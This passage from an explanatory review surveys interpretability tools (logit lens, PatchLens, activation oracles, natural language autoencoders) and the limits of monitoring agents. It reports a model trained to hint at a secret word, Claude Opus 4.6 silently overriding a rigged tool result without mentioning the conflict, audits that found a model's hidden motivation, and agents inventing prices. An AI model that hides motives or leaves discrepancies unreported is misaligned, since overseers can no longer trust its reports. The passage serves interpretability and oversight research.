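Trait vectors and probes can measure only what researchers chose in advance. Other methods turn activations into words. A model's last step converts activations into likely next words, and the simplest of these methods, the logit lens, applies that step to earlier layers. For example, when a model is halfway through processing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the logit lens might already turn one layer's activation into "France" and "Paris".

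Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with people who aren't experts. Their browser tool, *PatchLens*, displays these words layer by layer and lets people move an activation from one prompt to another to see whether the answer changes. Sixty-one people with no formal background in AI used either PatchLens or an established interactive guide to how language models are built, then answered 13 questions about how models produce text.

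| | PatchLens | Established guide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. PatchLens clearly encouraged people to experiment, but it did not detectably improve what they knew. It is for learning about models in general, and nobody used it to check an assistant's work.

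Activation oracles are models that answer questions about another model's activations. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model was trained to make the user guess a secret word without saying the word itself. The oracle read the word, "tree", from the model's activations. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. A reader of the conversation could then work out the same answer without the oracle.

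Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first copy turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the first copy's reward. The trained systems' reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

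In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate method that traces influences inside the model supported this. Ordinary code could have caught the mismatch by comparing the reply with the tool's logged output, but the activations also offered an explanation of how it happened.

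The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred at several points in the text. They could test this only for claims about the text the model was reading, and claims about the model's beliefs are harder to check.

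Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the training goal requires a description to contain enough information to identify an activation, but doesn't require it to be true. Suppose the phrase "worried about the price" appeared whenever a model read a hotel page. The second copy could learn to rebuild the right activation from that phrase even if nothing in the model resembled worry. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answers this objection. When they changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the activation to match, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that such edits show a causal link to the output, but not that the description names the state correctly.

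More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, under the usual training method, descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but also include more unsupported details. It proposes a different training signal that limits this increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that reduce false claims, let the method use activations from several layers and positions, and help it work better on long transcripts. Their tests include catching a model that has silently made something up. But they found that long training could worsen performance on some tests.

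The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes methods of this kind as particularly accessible to human users. That accessibility could also be a risk. Fluent reasoning text already raises trust without reliably helping people catch errors, and a sentence presented as the model's hidden thoughts might be even more persuasive. These methods have mainly been tested in audits, where researchers or other AI systems look for problems in a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit in which AI auditors uncovered a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. Whether the descriptions would help end users catch more mistakes remains untested.

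### What stands in the way for agents

Karny and colleagues suggest that a similar dashboard could one day monitor agents during long tasks. The first obstacle is that an application using a closed model receives the model's text but not its activations, which is why both sunburst studies used small open models. The company that runs a closed model could calculate and share the scores, but users would have to trust that they were accurate. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could mislead users by displaying a lower sycophancy score than it had measured.

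A run with several agents may involve several models, and each model needs its own trait vectors and scale. A sycophancy score of 0.4 for the coordinating agent would not mean the same as 0.4 for a flight-search agent built on another model. If an outside company owned the flight-search agent, it would probably keep the agent's activations private. The payment tool may be ordinary software, which has no activations.

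Another difficulty is that the sunburst changes when the user sends a message, but the traveller may send one message and then wait while the agent makes dozens of tool calls. Software would have to take a new reading of the model's internal state at each step. This requires little computation with a trait vector but much more with written descriptions, which take about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

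Even an accurate trait score is little help in predicting what an agent will do next. The traveller can't learn from a low sycophancy score whether the agent is about to pay, or whether $420 includes taxes. A probe for invented or uncertain prices would be more useful, but it may detect no doubt in the model's activations if the model has taken $420 to be the full price. Measuring a model can reveal information it has and doesn't report, but not a fact on a page it never opened.

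A more specific probe would still raise false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of invented prices and wrongly flags 5% of other steps. In a run of 300 steps with one invented price, it would raise about 15 false alarms, and only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. If the software checked only the two prices that lead to payments, and one of them was invented, about 95% of the alarms would be correct. The agent could then look up the flagged price again before asking the traveller to approve it.
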